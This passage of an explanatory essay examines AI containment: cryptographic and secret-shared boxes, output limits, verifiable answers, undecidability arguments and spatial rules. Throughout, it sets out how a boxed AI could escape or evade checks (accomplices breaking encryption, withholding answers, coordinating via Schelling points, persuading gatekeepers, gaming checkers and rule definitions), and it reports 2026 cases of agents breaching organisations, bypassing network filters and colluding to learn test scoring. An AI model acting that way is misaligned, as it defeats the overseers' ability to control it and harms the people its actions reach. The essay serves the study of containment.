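The bulldozer engineers could use a shorter version. Their checking program would test whether the design uses only listed materials and whether it moves enough earth in a simulation. The key holder would decrypt the result and, if it was 1, decrypt the design. If the design failed, the engineers would learn only that it failed. A design that passes might still be unsafe to build, and whether any program could check an AI for safety is disputed.

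Encryption both helps and hinders the tests that Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to support. A run is perfectly repeatable because the circuit is fixed, and wiping the machine resets it. But the developers can't read the logs. A tripwire meant to halt the AI when it plans to deceive them would also have to run under encryption, and all it could do is blank out the answer. The machine would still have to run for the full time, because stopping early would reveal that the tripwire had gone off.

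### Why a detectable effect would break the encryption

Christiano argues that an AI running this way has no detectable effect on the world until someone decrypts something. His argument starts from the definition of secure encryption. Suppose an attacker picks two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient method of guessing does noticeably better than chance.

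Now let the two messages be programs. *A* is the dangerous AI, and *B* is a harmless program of the same length, such as one that counts upwards. The machine runs whichever it receives for the same number of steps. Let *D* be any feasible test that someone could apply to the surroundings. It might measure radio waves in the next room or look out of the window to see whether the city is still there. *D* gives 1 if it detects an effect and 0 if it doesn't. Its power to tell the programs apart is

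| P(*D* = 1 when the machine runs encrypted *A*) − P(*D* = 1 when it runs encrypted *B*) |

If this difference were large, an attacker could use it to break the encryption. The attacker would run an unknown ciphertext, which needs only the public key, and apply the test. Suppose the lights went out in 75% of runs with the AI and 25% of runs with the counting program. An attacker who guessed "AI" whenever the lights went out and "counting program" otherwise would be right 75% of the time, instead of 50% by chance. So if the encryption is secure, no feasible test can show a noticeable difference.

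This is close to noninterference, which required the clerk's screen to look the same with or without the AI's commands. Unlike noninterference, encryption allows effects that nobody could feasibly detect, but this matters little because a catastrophe is easy to detect.

Encryption also blocks several of the escape routes described in earlier sections. An attack like RowHammer works by reading certain rows of memory in a certain pattern, but here the circuit fixes the order in which the machine reads its memory. The AI also can't make its circuits transmit a radio message, because the numbers in them depend on the operators' random choices, which the AI never saw. The machine still gives off heat and radio waves, but they look the same as they would if it were running the counting program.

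A commenter on the post raised an objection that doesn't depend on physics. An AI might influence its keepers without sending them anything, for example by simulating people whose welfare they care about, so that they feel they have to intervene. Christiano replied that running the AI under encryption is no worse than having its code exist. He seems to be right about the run itself, because the keepers would be reacting to what they had worked out about the program, and they could work that out without running it.

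### Who the adversary is and where the key sits

In the proof, the adversary is an outside observer, a person or device that looks at the ciphertexts and the room and tries to learn something about the program. The AI is the encrypted message, though people often picture it as a codebreaker working from the inside. Within the program, it computes on ordinary bits, just as it would on any other computer, and the enormous numbers that stand for those bits exist only outside.

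The guarantee holds only while the secret key stays away from the machine running the AI. The proof covers the long run under encryption, but the operators also have to encrypt the AI at the start and decrypt something at the end, and those steps handle plain data. Equipment that handles plain data can leak it even when the encryption is unbreakable. During the Second World War, the American army and navy used Bell Telephone's 131-B2 to combine messages with random keys, a method that is mathematically unbreakable. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory spiked whenever the machine worked, and that the spikes revealed the message.

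Christiano saw this problem and suggested that a very cautious operator could do the calculations involving the key on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably guarantee that they leaked nothing. For a formal proof of security, he would destroy the key, though revealing the final message would then require another cryptographic tool.

The key holder also has to know that a ciphertext is the checking program's result before decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption hides data but doesn't stop anyone from changing it, and anyone with the public key can encrypt a 1. A technician who wanted the answer released could give the key holder a fresh encryption of 1 and claim that it came from the checking program, or hand over the AI's entire output in place of the result. One remedy is to run the same circuit on several machines controlled by different people. If the machines start from the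 same ciphertexts and follow the same steps, their final ciphertexts should be identical, so the key holder can refuse to decrypt if they differ.

### If the hardness assumption is false

If there is a fast way to solve the approximate common divisor problem, the proof fails, but the AI doesn't necessarily escape. It doesn't hold the ciphertexts, so knowing how to break them gives it no way out. The computer's heat and radio waves still depend on the ciphertexts, but they could carry the AI's message only to a person or device that broke the encryption.

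The danger is therefore an outside accomplice who can break the encryption and has access to the machine. They could read whatever the AI had written for them and reply by encrypting a message with the public key. They could also recover the AI's code and run it without a box, which would be worse than a leaked message. Anyone who copies the ciphertexts today can wait for a better way to break the encryption, so it has to hold for as long as a copy exists. The protocol requires destroying Hal after the run, but that helps only if nobody has copied the ciphertexts.

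Another copy of the same AI would make a good accomplice. If a company runs its model under encryption in one building and sells access to an unencrypted copy from another, an AI with the same mathematical abilities is already running outside the encryption.

### AIs as codebreakers

This worry is realistic because AIs can already find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. For its smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of finding the key by a factor of 67 million, from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing,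 and the person overseeing the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

The same model also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for ordinary data, by 200 to 800 times. The weakened version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10.

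Neither result affects homomorphic encryption. HAWK relies on the problem of recognising when two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same apart from a rotation. The attack used a symmetry in HAWK's own lattice, and Anthropic says that it doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. The integer scheme relies on approximate common divisors. Most practical homomorphic schemes rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations with small errors added.

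A later result came closer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four more papers, with results it had found using unreleased models. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main one as a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. Most practical homomorphic encryption depends on Ring-LWE, a form of LWE with extra algebraic structure that makes it faster to use.

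The new attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the key size but much more slowly than an exponential. A typical example is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. Doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 raises that from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to 2¹²¹, whereas 2ⁿ would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸. So designers who lengthen keys in response to better attacks would gain much less security than they had expected.

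Nobody can carry out the attack, because it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The observable universe doesn't have enough atoms for such a machine. Vaikuntanathan, one of the designers of the integer scheme, told NPR that the findings were no reason to panic about the encryption that protects banks. At the key sizes in current standards, the older attacks are still faster. The security engineer Keegan Ryan also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the new algorithms do not break lattice cryptography.

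The standard should be higher for an AI box than for a bank, though, because the hardness assumption has to hold against methods that nobody has found yet, including methods that only an AI could find. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind Ring-LWE uses, and raise its confidence in unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group agrees that the other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, but notes that such systems are less efficient. Builders of an encrypted box could switch to them for extra safety, but the machine would be slower.

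Researchers have few other mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who says they "desperately need" some, at least as a backup. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is more hopeful. Because the world is already changing its encryption methods, he thinks this is the best possible time for AIs to become good at attacking them, and that the mathematical problems that survive will deserve more trust. He allows for two exceptions. AIs might undermine all the hard problems, or public-key encryption might be impossible, leaving only simpler kinds of secrecy. Homomorphic encryption with a public key would fail in either case.

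### What it costs

For now, encryption's main weakness as a way to contain an AI is that it is slow. One critic of the idea estimates that homomorphic encryption makes computation between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times slower. A design that would otherwise take the bulldozer AI an hour would take about six weeks at the low end and 114 years at the high end. The slowdown from protected hardware is negligible by comparison.

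The critic's figures are not very consistent. In the same estimate, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds for plain ones. That is billions of times slower, far outside the stated range. Part of the explanation may be that many schemes can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and multiply them all in a single operation. If a 9-second operation handled 8,192 numbers, each one would take about a millisecond, roughly a million times longer than usual. Packing suits language models because most of their computation is long lists of multiplications. But they also use steps such as picking the larger of two numbers, which is trivial on plain data and slow on ciphertexts.

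The critic also gives a formula for the amount of computation required, λ⁴ × 2^L, where *L* is the circuit's depth, meaning the number of steps that have to happen one after another. This would rule out encrypted AI, because going from a depth of 20 to 60 would multiply the computation by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and a large AI's circuit is far deeper than 60.

But the formula is wrong for any scheme that uses bootstrapping. Without bootstrapping, each layer of multiplications can double the number of digits in the noise, so the key has to double in length too, and the computation required does grow exponentially with depth. Bootstrapping resets the noise, so each step takes about the same amount of computation however many came before it. The total is the number of steps multiplied by a large fixed amount that depends on λ.

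Special chips might reduce the overhead. The critic thinks it could fall to a factor of 10 to 100 if several breakthroughs occur, which would give the engineers their design in between ten hours and four days. That could be tolerable for a single important question, but not for a company that sells millions of answers. The critic also doubts that a company would accept even a tenfold increase in the cost of training while its competitors trained without encryption.

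Training raises another difficulty, which Christiano's story avoids because Hal arrives as a finished design that nobody has run. Developers make today's AIs by running them repeatedly and adjusting their weights. If they encrypt an AI only after training, it has already run many times without encryption, and an unencrypted copy exists. To prevent that, they would have to encrypt the training as well, which takes far more computing than answering one question.

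### Splitting the AI among three computers

Another method needs no hardness assumption. It uses secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing alone but give the data when enough of them are combined. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson worked out how to compute on such pieces in the 1980s, as did David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård separately. In July 2026 a programmer who had spent several years on encrypted boxes for AI proposed using this method in place of Christiano's.

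Suppose that three computers are to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that after 10 the numbers start again at 0. To share the secret 3, the owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line 3 + 5*x*. Each computer gets one point on it:

| | Computer 1 (*x* = 1) | Computer 2 (*x* = 2) | Computer 3 (*x* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3, from 3 + 5*x* | 8 | 2 | 7 |
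| Shares of 4, from 4 + 2*x* | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 10 | 6 |

Computer 1's share is 8, the value of the first line at *x* = 1. But each of the 11 possible secrets would give that value with exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random. So even unlimited computing power couldn't extract any information about the secret from this share.

Each computer adds its own two shares without communicating with the others. The results are points on the sum of the two lines, which starts at 3 + 4. Any two of these points are enough to recover that starting value. From 3 at *x* = 1 and 10 at *x* = 2, the owner finds that the slope is 7 and subtracts it from 3 to get −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

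Multiplication is harder. If each computer multiplies its two shares, the results are 4, 5 and 4, which lie on a curve instead of a line. Three points are still enough to determine the curve, and it starts at the right value, 12, which is 1 modulo 11. But another multiplication would bend the curve further, and three points would no longer be enough. So the computers have to turn the curve back into a line after every multiplication. To do this, they add a random number that none of them knows, reveal the total, and then each subtract their share of the random number from it. This takes a round of messages for each layer of multiplications.

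With addition and multiplication, the three computers can run any program, including an AI. Each computer handles what looks like a stream of random numbers, so Christiano's argument applies again. If the AI could make one of the computers do something noticeable, this would reveal information about the AI, but the shares on a single computer contain none. This time the argument would hold even if someone found a clever algorithm, so the attacks on lattices are irrelevant.

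The conditions are strict. The computers must follow the protocol, each must have its own source of randomness, and every pair must have a channel that the third can't read. Most importantly, no two of the three may pool their shares, because two points determine the line. With five computers and suitable curves, any two can pool all the data they hold without it revealing anything. With only two computers, the method can't run arbitrary programs.

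Whether these conditions hold depends on buildings and people, not just mathematics. The programmer recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart, because researchers have confirmed leaks from isolated machines at distances of up to 87.5 metres and suspect that some reach further. He would also put each computer in its own Faraday cage, preferably underground, with a single secure wire to each of the others.

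To show that the method works, he wrote a Python program that used it to run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can, in principle, carry out any computation. One step of a large pattern took about a second, three times as long as without protection. Homomorphic encryption slows programs down far more, but the test kept all three sets of shares on the same computer, so the messages between them, normally the slow part of the method, took almost no time.

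His other tests hint at how much multiplication slows the computation. A simple row of 256 cells ran at about 133,000 steps a second when its rule needed only additions, and at about 4,000 when the rule also needed multiplications. The gap would widen with real distances between the computers. If an AI's computation has a million layers of multiplications, each needing one message, computers a kilometre apart would spend at least 3.3 seconds waiting for signals to arrive. That delay hardly matters, but a kilometre may not be enough to stop the people in charge of the computers from meeting. Computers on opposite sides of the world, 20,000 kilometres apart, would spend more than 18 hours waiting.

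The programmer's earlier plan used a quantum encryption scheme by Min Liang that seemed to offer perfect secrecy and to slow programs down by a factor of three at most. He later found a flaw in the scheme that let him extract information about the hidden program. When he announced the plan, he had estimated that even a box with a proof of secrecy and the approval of thousands of cryptographers would have only about a 5% chance of containing a superintelligence.

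A reader of that announcement asked why anyone would run an AI whose output nobody could see. The programmer answered that running a superintelligence is never useful, but if someone did it anyway, he wanted it done inside a box. He thought even 256 decrypted bits, about 32 typed characters, would be too many if people studied them closely. The reader also questioned whether a formal proof was worth having for its own sake if it showed only that an AI with no way to communicate stays in its box. Christiano's protocol is more ambitious because it is meant to get an answer out.

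### The power of the key holder

A box that worked would give great power to the holder of its secret key, who would decide whether and when an answer comes out and who sees it. The critic of encryption costs argues that if the AI inside is much more capable than people, this power could be as dangerous as an AI with bad goals, even if the key holders mean well.

Encryption makes this power harder to supervise. An inspector sees only random-looking numbers and can't tell whether the AI is designing bulldozers or weapons. The programmer who proposed using three computers also worries that if some future AI could suffer, a cruel owner could mistreat it inside such a box and nobody else would be able to find out.

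The obvious remedy is to split the key among several people. Under threshold decryption, a ciphertext can be decrypted only if enough key holders agree, say five out of seven. Guillotine has a similar rule for loosening isolation. The holders could represent different countries or institutions. The critic estimates that splitting the computation among them as well would multiply the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption by another factor of 100 or more.

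The three-computer scheme doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the owner who deals out the shares and collects the results still learns everything that is hidden from the three computers. To spread the power, the designers would have to ensure that no single person ever receives all the final shares, and that the group holding them reveals a result only after a vote. This would work only if the group's members didn't collude, which the secrecy of the computation also requires.

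### What the operators have to define

Like a sandbox, neither method needs a definition of what counts as the AI, and neither contains an unencrypted copy on someone else's machine. Encryption contains everything that runs under the key, including any subagent the AI has written to do part of the work. Secret sharing contains everything the computers hold only as shares. The operators can't tell which of the hidden bits are the AI.

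Encryption also makes the AI's footprint, the difference it makes to the world against a stated baseline, unusually easy to describe. The baseline is a harmless program of the same length, running under the same encryption for the same time. Both programs use the same amount of electricity and give off the same heat. As long as the encryption holds and the key stays isolated, they differ detectably only in what the key holder decrypts and in what people do as a result. The operators can count the decrypted bits exactly. The result of the check is one bit, and a one-kilobyte bulldozer design adds eight thousand more if they release it.

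## What external containment can and cannot stop

Even a perfect barrier has to let the AI's answers out, but the operators can measure how much those answers could convey. Suppose the bulldozer engineers ask the AI 20 questions, and it can reply to each only with "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply has three possible values, so the number of different sets of replies is

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

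This is about 3.5 billion possible messages, or just under 32 bits, about the size of four typed characters. But 32 bits can single out one person from more than a third of the world's population, so the size of a message is a poor guide to its importance.

### Narrowing the output

The count is right only if the replies differ only in content. If the AI can also choose when to reply during a ten-minute run, and someone notes the time to the nearest second, each reply has 3 × 600 = 1,800 possible forms. Twenty replies can then convey about 216 bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a sequel to his post on encrypted boxes, Christiano prevents this with a filter that accepts the AI's message at any time in the first ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly ten minutes.

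Operators can limit the length of the AI's answers, the number of answers, or both. This works well for keeping in anything that has to be large, such as a copy of the AI's weights. But the limit has to cover everyone who uses the AI, for as long as they use it, because the bits add up. A company that answers a million yes-or-no questions a day releases 125 kilobytes a day, which is enough for a sizeable program. A single careless user could also get a program out by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on.

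Resetting means returning the AI to its starting state after each answer. An AI that remembers nothing can't study how the engineers reacted to its last design or keep track of a plan spread over many answers. But the engineers remember, and the bulldozers they have built still exist. If they paste an old design into a new request and ask for improvements, they give the AI back part of its memory through the approved input.

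### Answers that a program can check

Operators can also limit their questions to problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions a short program can check. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 89 by 97. If a filter releases only answers that pass such a check, the AI can send any other message only by encoding it in a correct answer.

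*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* points out that the AI's remaining influence depends on the number of correct answers. If there is only one, the AI can give it or stay silent, which is one bit of influence. If there are *N*, the AI can give any of them or stay silent, which is up to log₂(*N* + 1) bits. Silence can also be useful to the AI. A commenter on the post suggested that it might refuse to answer because it expected the operators to try again with a similar AI and a larger computer.

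The bulldozer engineers' test restricts the AI far less than multiplication does. If only one possible design in a billion passes, the test removes about 30 of the 8,000 bits of choice in a one-kilobyte design, leaving the AI about 7,970 to use as it likes.

Christiano's sequel describes a scheme meant to take this choice away from the AI. The filter shows the operators only whether a design passed, not the design itself. They use these results to work out a passing design one bit at a time, with a fresh AI for each question. Suppose designs are four bits long, and 0110, 1011 and 1100 would pass. The operators ask for a passing design that begins with 0, and the filter reports success. They ask the next AI for one that begins with 00, and the filter reports failure, so the second bit must be 1. A request for 010 fails, so the third bit is also 1, and a request for 0110 succeeds. The operators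 end up with 0110 because it is the first passing design in numerical order, and the AIs had no say in which of the three it would be.

This takes at least one question per bit, but Christiano also describes a faster version. The operators add random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions, until only one is left. The filter can then release that solution whole, because the AI has no others to choose from. He estimates that 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion bits long.

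An AI can't fake a success, because the filter checks the design itself. But it can fake a failure by withholding a design it has found. If every AI withheld designs beginning with 0, the operators would get 1011 instead. Christiano's remedy was to reward each AI for a success and punish it for a failure, and to use AIs that cared more about the reward and punishment than about anything they could gain by lying.

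Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, objected in the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that separate AIs could coordinate without contact. Each could work out that the others were in the same position and settle on the same plan. Christiano replied that an AI would still be punished for staying silent, even if later AIs gained from its silence. Another commenter accepted that reasoning but doubted the premise, since an AI that took over the world might be able to undo its punishment. Christiano eventually added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

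The part that failed depended on what the AIs wanted, so it was not external containment. The filter works whatever they want. Each question releases one bit, and in the faster version a design that fails the test is never released. Whether a passing design is safe depends on the test. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. If so, a cure picked at random would be as deadly as one picked by an enemy.

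### Why a few bits can do great harm

Throttling, resetting and checking all reduce the number of bits that an AI controls. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on bits does not limit harm if the sender is strategic, meaning it can reason about the effects of what it sends. He starts from Lampson's problem, in which a program leaks a customer's data to the program's owner. Suppose the customer's record is 10,000 bits long and the program can leak only one bit. A program with no strategy might leak any bit of the record, such as part of a postcode, which would do the customer almost no harm. A strategic program would use its one bit to answer the most damaging yes-or-no question about the customer, such as whether she has a particular illness.

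The owner also has to know which question the bit answers. Ordinary programs would need to have the question set in advance or use extra bits to specify it. But two strategic agents with the same general knowledge may both recognize which fact about a customer is the most damaging, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. Because each side finds it independently, they don't need any of the channel's capacity to agree on it.

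Schroeder de Witt accepts the classical limits on leaked bits. His objection is to inferring from them that the harm is limited too, which he thinks is valid only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and the receiver have too little in common for the same harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The channel can carry less information than the most harmful fact contains.

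Throttling can often keep a channel's capacity below what a harm requires when the harm requires a lot of data, as when an AI tries to copy out its weights. It is much less practical for protecting a yes-or-no fact, which contains at most one bit of information, and less if one answer is much more likely than the other. For example, if one customer in 100 has an illness, whether a given customer has it contains about 0.08 bits of information on average. A channel limited to less than that would be nearly useless for sending a bill.

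A capable optimiser is strategic by definition, so a box can hold one only if it meets one of the other two conditions. Engineers who ask an AI whether a bulldozer's brakes are safe share an understanding with it of what "yes" means, even though they are not its accomplices. If they start production when it answers "yes", its one-bit answer determines whether a dangerous machine goes on sale. They could prevent this only by testing the brakes themselves or by not acting on the answer.

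Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that some researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker instead of by counting bits. But in their models the analyst specifies in advance what the attacker values, while strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact themselves, using shared knowledge that an overseer may not have. He also doubts that more capable monitors would offset this advantage, because they mainly help defenders detect messages and reduce capacity, and neither limits how much harm the remaining bits can do. He concludes that, unless something restricts the agents' reasoning or their shared knowledge, only their goals can protect the customer. External containment would then depend on internal containment in the cases where people most want a barrier.

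### The gatekeeper experiments

Free conversation is a much wider channel than a list of yes-or-no answers. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky tested it by playing a superintelligent AI in a box and trying to talk another person, the gatekeeper, into letting the AI out. The AI side often won, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a report about safeguards by the think tank RAND. It suggests that these results may have helped persuade early AI safety researchers that containment was a dead end.

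These games are weak evidence for that conclusion. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. He played only a few games, against volunteers who knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in. A gatekeeper guarding a real AI might be more stubborn, but a superintelligent AI might also be more persuasive than a human.

The experiments refute the claim that nobody would ever open the box. They don't show how often a trained guard would open it, and they tell us little about a box whose keeper sees only 32 bits. They also don't cover an arrangement like Guillotine's, in which an AI would have to persuade five of seven administrators.

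### Whether anyone can check an AI from a hostile source

In Christiano's encrypted protocol, the gatekeeper is a program that checks whether the AI that Hal has designed is safe. Yudkowsky doubted that such a program would ever be useful, because it would matter only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and verify a safe AI that it designed, but could not build a safe AI directly. He considered that combination very unlikely.

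His reason was that the safety proofs he had in mind would help well-meaning programmers preserve their intentions while they built an AI and while the AI rewrote itself. These proofs would start from something fairly simple that trusted people had made. Proving that an enemy's finished program was safe would require considerably stronger methods.

Christiano answered in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* that the superintelligence could write the proof itself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a computer can do it. The operators would need only a formal language for stating what a safe AI is, though he conceded that stating it might be as hard as the original problem. He also thought it very unlikely that people would learn to build a safe AI before they could build a hostile one, so he expected a period in which a box might be their best option.

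A proof shows that a program meets a definition. If the definition leaves something out, a hostile AI can look for a program that meets it but causes harm that the definition doesn't rule out. One commenter said the hard part was choosing the axioms rather than proving the theorems.

If the checking program rejects a safe AI, the operators have only wasted a run, but accepting an unsafe one means the box has failed. Even very rare false acceptances are dangerous, because the AI chooses what to submit. A checker that wrongly accepts one unsafe program in a million might be good enough for programs written by people who weren't trying to fool it. But an AI that knows how the checker works can try a billion unsafe programs on its own copy of the checker and expect about 1,000 to pass.

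Another commenter proposed using several checkers built in different ways. If each of two checkers has an exploitable flaw with probability 0.5, and the flaws are independent, both have one with probability 0.25. The reply was that nobody could know whether the flaws were independent.

Yudkowsky's doubts apply fully to a complete AI, because nobody has a formal definition of a safe one, but they hardly apply to factoring, where a single multiplication defines a correct answer. In a note added to his post, Christiano similarly conceded that certifying a safe AI is probably incredibly difficult, but said operators could still use the box for problems whose answers they know how to check.

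Developers of today's language models rely on filters that look for harmful requests and answers, rather than on proofs. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

### The undecidability argument

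Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that perfect containment is impossible even in principle. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

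The proof about harm has five steps:

1. Suppose that someone has a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and reports correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, carries out an action that harms people.
3. *T* can't harm anyone while it is isolated. So HaltHarm causes harm if *T* stops, and causes none if *T* runs forever.
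4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that *T* stops, and the answer "harmless" means that it never does.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligent AI by assuming that it can run any program on any input and that at least one action open to it harms people. They call an AI containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A controller that did both without error would need Harm, so they conclude that no such controller is possible.

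Operators don't need a controller that allows every harmless program, as the definition requires, because a box can refuse any program it cannot clear. A simple controller could run each program in isolation for up to a million steps, and clear only those that stopped within that limit and never attempted an action on a list of forbidden ones. If the real run repeated the test exactly, no forbidden action would get through. The controller would refuse some harmless programs, including any that needed more than a million steps, but it would never have to solve the halting problem.

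*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, and stresses that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. A particular program can still be predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER accepts that an AI that ran arbitrary programs might defeat every checker, but sees no reason to build such an AI, because the problems that people want solved are not arbitrary. Designers could instead start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve that safety.

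Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as the software that schedules trains. But they argue that an AI meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions, because it has to take in the state of the world. They also accept that approximate checking can make the error rate as small as people like, though never zero. Both sides therefore agree that a checker can be safe if it refuses enough programs, but they disagree about how useful an AI can be if it runs only what the checker clears. The theorem doesn't settle how much usefulness would be lost.

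The proof simplifies the checker's task by treating harm as a distinct action. A controller can watch for an attempt to open a network connection, but it has no such signal for a bulldozer design whose brakes will fail after a thousand hours. The proof also doesn't rule out boxing, because many barriers work without predicting what the AI will do. A computer with no network connection prevents a break-in over the network even if nobody foresaw that the AI would try one.

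In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that even a small error rate is unacceptable, because there is no partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. He describes methods that limit an AI's capabilities as temporary measures at best. No barrier made by people would meet his standard. Babcock and colleagues set a lower standard because they want containment mainly for testing.

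### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, agents from two leading laboratories reached real computer systems from test or training environments. In some cases people had set up the boundary wrongly, and in others the agents got past a boundary.

Anthropic reported the clearest cases of boundaries that were set up wrongly. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

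The OpenAI cases look more like boundaries that failed under attack. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI also reported that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot.

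METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently investigated the July attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had made preventing such contact one of their six requirements. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

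A misconfigured test is evidence about how often people fail to close the box, not about how strong a properly closed box would be. Both matter equally to the people outside it. The OpenAI cases are more direct evidence against the barriers themselves, but only against the lighter kinds. Neither Guillotine nor an encrypted box has yet had to contain an agent that was trying to escape.

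## Rules, training and incentives that keep an AI inside

With internal containment, designers try to build an AI that doesn't look for a way out, whereas an external barrier has to stop any AI that does. They can give the AI a rule to stay in the box, train it until it stays by habit, or arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing by leaving.

### A rule about location

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine spatial restrictions, which are rules that confine an AI to a place. To follow a rule such as "Stay in this room", the AI must be able to represent itself, its location, which events it causes and which events affect it. This ought still to be one of the easier rules to write, because it doesn't mention anything as hard to define as harm or happiness.

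The bulldozer AI would need to represent itself, its location and its place in the causal order. Without a representation of itself, it couldn't tell whether the rule covers a search program it has written, so the designers have to decide what counts as the AI. Its location is less obvious than a person's, because the same software may be in memory, on a backup disk and in transit over a cable at the same time. It has to know its place in the causal order because it could stay on its own machine while sending a message that starts a program on another.

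The box also needs a definition, and nothing the AI does should be able to change what that definition covers. "This lead box" is inadequate because the AI could move the box by lorry or reshape its walls. A cube three metres on each side, with walls ten centimetres thick, contains about 5.4 cubic metres of lead. Rolled into foil a hundredth of a millimetre thick, the same lead would enclose a cube 300 metres on each side. If the AI stretched the walls around the computer centre next door, it could use a thousand more computers without leaving the lead box.

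Defining the room by a set of coordinates has different problems. If the designers measure from the Sun, a three-metre room leaves its coordinates within a ten-thousandth of a second, because the Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second. If they measure from the corner of the building, the AI could move the corner. Latitude, longitude and height are harder to tamper with, since the AI would have trouble moving the Earth, but they still depend on the AI's understanding of space.

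Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom propose that the AI shut down if it leaves the box or if there is a change in its ontology, the set of objects and relations it uses to describe the world. The designers then don't have to foresee how the AI would apply their rule once it no longer thought in their terms. But the AI has to notice the change, and its other goals may give it a reason not to. If its goal is to move earth, and it expects to move 320 cubic metres by continuing to run and none after a shutdown, it does better by avoiding any experiment that might overturn its understanding of physics.

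### When the AI changes its physics

Their example is an AI whose limits are written in Newtonian terms and which then discovers relativity. Suppose all its hardware must fit within ten metres. In Newtonian physics, the hardware has the same length for every observer, but in relativity its length depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to it. Hardware that is 12.5 metres long to someone in the room is 10 metres long to someone passing at 60% of the speed of light. An AI seeking more space could truthfully claim to comply, because its designers never specified who does the measuring.

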